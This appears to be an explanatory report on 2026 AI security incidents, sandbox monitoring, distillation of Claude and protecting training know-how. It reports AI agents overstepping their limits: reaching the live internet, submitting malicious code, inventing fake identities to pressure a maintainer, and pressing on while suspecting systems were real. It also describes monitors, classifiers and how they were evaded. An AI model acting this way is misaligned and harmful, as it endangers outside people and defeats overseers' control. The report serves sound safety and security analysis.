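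Anthropic has also built a live monitor that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but, like OpenAI's monitoring, it had the advantage of being tested on cases its developers already knew about.

### Who has to check

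Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, and Irregular supplied the environment. With this division, each company can easily assume the other has checked the isolation. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular.

A sensible arrangement would have the contractor run the connection test and the developer repeat it before giving the agent access to the model. The developer can enforce this, since the agent can't work without the model's API. Both parties should know who watches the run and who may stop it.

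This matters more when developers share a contractor, because one mistake could affect several of them at once. Even a developer that had fully secured its own machines would still have been exposed. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations with sandbox partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", and called for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Requiring a connection test would be a modest first step, because the test takes little effort and gives a clear result.

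### When the internet is on by design

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the test. No agent escaped its sandbox, but in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

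| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious attempt, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

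The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test itself, so the agents went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

AISI needed limits on what agents could do with the internet connection. An agent that needs to download a tool from GitHub doesn't need to open accounts there or message strangers. A connection test would not have helped, since it would only have confirmed that the internet was on as planned. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

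The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The rate of 9 in 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way if agents couldn't use what earlier ones had left online.

### What a test without safeguards can show

Anthropic and AISI, like OpenAI, had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in public products, so the incidents don't show how often a customer's agent would attack strangers. When Anthropic ran three of its incidents through its product classifiers, each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

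Although the classifiers were switched off, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, so the incidents are evidence of how the models behave when nothing else stops them. This matters for a developer's internal work, where people may use models without the product's safeguards. But the evidence comes from unusual tasks, in which the prompts told the agents to break into something.

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to the false statement in the prompt, saying in July that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. By September it considered this explanation too generous, at least for Mythos 5. It had shown separate copies of the model the results of the agent's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent's reasoning had clearly treated about 1 percent of the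 results that way.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often but continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of the replays.

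In July, Anthropic highlighted that the research model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It behaved much better when told that it could end an impossible task without penalty, ending the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

This suggests some easy improvements, which Anthropic has partly adopted. Its partners must confirm that each task is solvable and state which systems are in scope. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network setting is wrong, whereas the claim that there is no access becomes false and may lead the agent to assume real systems are simulated.

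However, instructions can't replace the network block. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic's runs went on for hundreds or thousands of actions after the opening prompt.

### What Anthropic paused, changed and resumed

Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic gave this account of its response on 31 August:

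| Work | What Anthropic paused | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity tests | All of them, briefly | Running again with the live monitor, and with stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| External cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | All of them | Running again under the new rules for partners |
| Reinforcement learning | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Mostly running again, with some environments awaiting manual review or a newer monitor |

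While the tests were paused, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, so the problem was not confined to one contractor. None of the misconfigurations led to a breach of outside systems, and Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August.

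The company expects newer models to behave better, but its results are mixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation tried to provoke such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower. The rates are still much too high for a developer to leave the network open and rely on the model to stop itself.

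Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. That should check Anthropic's account better than the company's own searches, the first of which missed a breach.

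## Copying a model's abilities or know-how without its files

A company can copy the abilities of another developer's model, or the methods behind it, without breaking in to take the weights. It can pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company can also learn a rival's methods from someone who knows them.

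### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | What pointed to the company |
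|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

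Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The individual requests also looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

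Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with help from industry partners who had seen the same behaviour. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

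### Other accusations and China's response

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The company repeated the accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim in the letter that Chinese companies now combine several methods, such as generating training data, cleaning it and using it to teach a model which answers are better. Google has disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News (2026).

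In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

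The warning supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the developers. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may be including later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters when Anthropic made further accusations against it in October, according to the Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

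### Why an upload limit doesn't help

An upload limit protects weights because they are large, but someone distilling a model needs only its answers, which are much smaller. Anthropic didn't say how long the answers were, but the US agencies' description of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. The table assumes that length and two bytes per token.

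| What leaves the servers | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges | 150 million | 0.3 GB |
| Moonshot AI's exchanges | 3.4 billion | 7 GB |
| MiniMax's exchanges | 13 billion | 26 GB |
| All three together | About 16.5 billion | 33 GB |
| The weights of a 1 TB model | None | 1,000 GB |

The text from all three campaigns together is about a thirtieth the size of the weights file. A service that sends customers 1 TB of text a day would send as much text as the campaigns did in 48 minutes. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as long coding tasks might, the total would be a third the size of the file.

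Some of the most useful answers contain very little information. For example, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers, and a grade out of ten takes less than four bits. Such grades help with reinforcement learning because the model in training needs a score for each attempt.

Distillation can also involve much more data. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. That count may include the distillers' questions as well as Claude's answers, but at two bytes per token, a trillion tokens is 2 TB, as much as a large model's weights.

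An upload limit wouldn't stop distillation, because it has to leave room for answers to paying customers, and distillers are paying customers. Replaying the answers on a verification server wouldn't help either, because the inference server is sending exactly what it should.

### What the copier gets

A distiller has only examples of what the original model does, so it can't run that model as someone who steals the weights can. It has to train its own, which takes chips, other data and skilled engineers. The new model learns mainly what the examples cover, so distillers choose them carefully.

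The examples can make up only a small part of a model's training. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens, and 16.5 billion is less than a thousandth of that. But a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer turns a model trained on a wide range of text into one that can carry out tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that work at this stage can greatly improve a model's abilities without the expense of retraining it from scratch.

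Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best example of what distillation might achieve. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, distilled hacking skills from American models while developing the model. A US government centre then rated GLM-5.3 the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. The rating doesn't show how good the model would have been at hacking without the distilled data.

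The same gap weakens the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them.

DeepSeek's finances suggest that distillation doesn't replace a developer's own work. The agencies call its reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better methods, including distillation. Distillation is probably a valuable shortcut mainly for companies that could already build a good model.

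A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, because someone collecting coding answers has no reason to collect refusals to help build weapons. Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around, according to CNN Chile. Anthropic is criticising a competitor, but the concern is reasonable because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Fewer refusals can also be useful, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in.

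### Whether distillation is theft

Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to competitors using it in secret. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the same American developers of training on other people's data without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own.

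These objections weaken the American companies' moral case. But Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.5, while the distillers of Claude allegedly used false identities and stolen payment methods. The objections also give a developer no reason to think its model's abilities can't be copied, since they suggest that copying is common.

Anthropic also has a political interest in how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. It supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and opponents can cite good Chinese models as evidence that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic replies that these models depend heavily on abilities taken from American ones, and that distilling at this scale itself requires advanced chips. Its February report does not measure how much those abilities contribute.

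### Checking accounts and watching for patterns

A developer can make it harder to open false accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that distillers had used most often. Honest students and small companies therefore have to prove more about themselves before they can start work.

A developer can also look for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large company. They also recommend that developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they find, because distillers spread their requests across all of them. These checks can also flag an honest start-up, for example if its traffic jumps overnight after it launches a popular product.

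The agencies' most troubling recommendation is to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it. Distillers are more likely to notice, since the agencies say they already test the quality of the answers they receive. CNN Chile reports that Zhipu found Claude Fable 5's safeguards were degrading its attempts and switched to an older Claude model and to one from another developer. An open refusal would be fairer to honest customers because they could complain.

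None of these checks catches someone who distills a model without opening an account. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

### Withholding the reasoning

The most valuable text for a distiller is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For a maths problem, the reasoning shows how to break the problem into steps and recover from a mistake, which a correct answer alone does not.

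Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from users but can't delete it after each answer, because Claude may need it to continue a long task. Instead, the customer's software sends it back in protected form with the next request. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes new limits on this process. For some recent models, API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can't edit some parts of the earlier conversation. Older Claude models, which have weaker protection, can't read reasoning from the latest ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning.

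Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. One laboratory had tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. If customers sent 100 million legitimate requests a day, it could still wrongly block nearly 100,000 of them.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers may also have to pay for answers they never receive. Some developers had to change their software to work with the new rules. Users who see only a summary of the model's reasoning are also less likely to spot where the model went wrong.

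### How well the defences work

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests the company's new defenses reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours.

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform, and that nobody has audited them. The count may omit attempts that Anthropic fails to recognise, and it doesn't include whatever distillers now take from other developers. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic admits it hasn't yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

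Even a real reduction of 99 percent might not be enough. It would cut the 16 million exchanges in the February report to 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. How useful those would be depends on how carefully the distiller chooses its questions.

### Know-how that fits into a conversation

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models doesn't need to collect millions of their answers. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to arrange a model's parts or select its training data. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

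A thief who steals a method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them one model. But they need enough chips, data and engineers to use the method, so know-how is most useful to a strong competitor.

Some of the most important methods are easy to explain. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that someone could have given away the attention mechanism, the central idea behind current language models, in a casual conversation at a party. The report says that know-how lacks the "size defense" that weights get from being large files.

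Know-how can take up far less data than a model's weights. A half-hour phone call at 150 words a minute contains about 4,500 words, or 27 KB of text. The weights of a 1 TB model are 37 million times as large. Under an upload limit of 1 TB a day, the text of the call would take about two thousandths of a second to send. Even a covert channel that carries one bit per second could send it in two and a half days, and the people on the phone don't need the company's network at all.

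### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- placing a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of an employee in an apparently innocent conversation
- learning it from a former employee
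- planting training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place

Most of the new routes for stealing know-how, such as photographing a whiteboard, would be useless for stealing weights, because a model's weights can be a trillion numbers that take up terabytes.

The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. These attacks need little skill because they depend on the developer's mistakes. They are also hard to prevent with secrecy rules, since researchers may not realise which details are secret. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may find it hard to tell whether a stranger who asks a good technical question at a conference is after secrets or just curious.

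A developer's own AI tools can leak know-how too. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code, it may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who has no permission to see it. Microsoft 365 Copilot avoids this problem by drawing only on data that the employee who asks has permission to see.

The list is based on the judgement of 20 experts. Half attended a workshop in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. Most worked in security, and RAND's table of their expertise shows only one in AI research. Having so few AI researchers matters less for the list of attacks than for judging how much the defences would disrupt research.

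### Dividing the know-how

Researchers have to carry a developer's know-how in their heads, so the developer can't keep it in one guarded place, but it can make sure that few people know all of it. Compartmentalisation does this by dividing the know-how into parts and giving each person access only to the parts their job requires, which extends the principle of least privilege from files to knowledge.

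Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. They illustrate the levels with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen selects training data on another team and needs to know how the data affects the recipe's efficiency.

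| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What someone who takes over her account or her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe | The recipe, and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary | Her team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but requests to many teams would set off an alert |
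| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark for its recipient | The same, but the mark could identify the source of a leak |
| ISL5 | An office passes on her request, and two people bring the summary on a portable drive | The same, with no network connection to the training team |

At ISL2, the whole recipe is no longer available to every employee. This is the largest improvement for the least effort, since it only requires managers to think before they share information. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code names, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces the boundaries. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all the computers in one still can't read the files in another.

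Compartments limit how much one person can give away, but a member of the training team still knows the recipe and could explain it to someone else. The upper levels therefore also restrict how staff live and work. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something wrong. ISL5 bans remote work on secret methods and may require researchers to live on site.

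### The price in research speed

Dr Chen gets an answer at every level, but with each successive level it takes longer and tells her less. At ISL1, she might notice something in the recipe that the training team had missed, while a summary written by someone else would cover only what she thought to ask about.

The delays add up when each question depends on the previous answer. In an invented example, a project needs 20 such exchanges. They would take less than three working days at an hour each, but 60 working days, or about three months, if approvals and a courier stretched each exchange to three working days. RAND gives no estimate of its own and says only that the constraints become noticeable at ISL3 and would probably change how the whole organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5.

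The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the upper levels were worth the cost.

One way to judge whether compartmentalizing research protects a developer's lead is to compare the progress the developer would lose with the progress a rival would gain from leaks. If compartments slowed research by 20 percent, the developer would lose nearly five months of progress over two years. They would protect its lead only if they prevented leaks from advancing the rival by more than that. The benefit also depends on how long a secret would have lasted without a leak, because other researchers may discover the same method within weeks, or customers may work it out from how the product behaves.

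A developer could keep most of its methods at ISL2 and reserve stricter compartments for the few that would help a rival most or make a dangerous ability easier to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the developer to decide which methods should be secret. Even a developer that wants only a few strict compartments has to decide early, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to prepare, and the developer can't make people forget what they have already learned.
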